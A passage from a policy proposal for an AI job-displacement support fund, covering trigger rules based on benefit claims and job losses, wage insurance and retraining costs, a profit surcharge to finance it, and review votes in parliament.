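| Forecast duty | Every six months the statistics office publishes a low, middle and high estimate of job losses by occupation. Ministers must reply within 60 days | The range will be so wide that ministers can choose the estimate that suits them |
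| Trigger | Support starts when, for two quarters, benefit claims from an occupation are 50 per cent above their level before the law and its jobs are 5 per cent below theirs | Figures for small occupations are unreliable, and industries will lobby over how to define them |
| Default | A standard package begins after 30 days unless parliament approves another. If the fund runs short, employers pay more and new wage-insurance claims pay less | Benefits could fall just when most people need them |
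| Funding | A surcharge of one percentage point on company profits, until the fund holds $2 billion | Firms that never use AI would pay, while foreign AI developers might pay nothing |
| Review date | A published evaluation after one year and a vote in parliament after two. The rules continue unless parliament changes them | Every vote is a chance to weaken the plan |

Ministers would have to publish what they would spend under both the low and the high estimate, so they could not respond only to the convenient one. The office would also compare its earlier forecasts with what had happened. To measure adoption, it would ask firms which tasks they had handed over to AI completely.

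The trigger would compare current figures with a fixed starting level, so it would not switch off merely because losses had lasted a long time. An occupation that started with 200,000 workers and 4,000 claimants would qualify when it had 6,000 claimants and no more than 190,000 jobs. The 2,000 extra claimants would raise the national unemployment rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible, because a displaced translator needs the same help whatever the cause. Requiring both a fall in jobs and a rise in claims for two quarters would prevent some false alarms, but not all.

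Under a separate trigger for beginners, employers would receive subsidies for first jobs when hiring of young people in an occupation fell 20 per cent below its starting level. Based on the French hiring figures, the most exposed occupations would have qualified, but the least exposed would not.

Every displaced worker would get an adviser. Those who took lower-paid jobs would get wage insurance on the old American terms, and others could retrain with 26 extra weeks of benefits. Unions and employers would negotiate which courses the fund paid for, but could not stop the package from starting. If 1 per cent of the workforce lost their jobs in a year, the cost might be:

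| Support | People | Cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 100,000 | $1,000 | $100 million |
| Wage insurance | 50,000 | $5,600 | $280 million |
| Retraining and extra benefits | 25,000 | $23,000 | $575 million |
| Subsidised first jobs | 5,000 | $9,000 | $45 million |
| Total | | | $1 billion |

The surcharge would raise that amount, equal to 0.2 per cent of wages, in one year and fill the fund in two. Taxing profits avoids having to define AI and does not make workers more expensive to employ. If job losses stayed low, parliament could end the surcharge and return the money, so companies would lose little.

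The fund could not pay for a very fast transition. If 8.75 per cent of workers lost their jobs in one year, as at the peak of Levy Yeyati's fast path, the same support would cost $8.75 billion, and the fund would cover less than a quarter of it. The state would have to guarantee the rest. The default could spread part of a shortfall by raising the surcharge by half a point and paying new wage-insurance claimants 40 per cent of the pay gap instead of 50. People already receiving payments would keep the old rate, so that anyone accepting a job could rely on the income.

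If the law took effect in July 2027, parliament would vote on it by July 2029. That could be too late if AI adoption were fast, so two consecutive forecasts above the high estimate would bring the vote forward to within three months. Parliament could still repeal everything, as several governments did with their pension rules, but only in a public vote with the latest forecast available to members.
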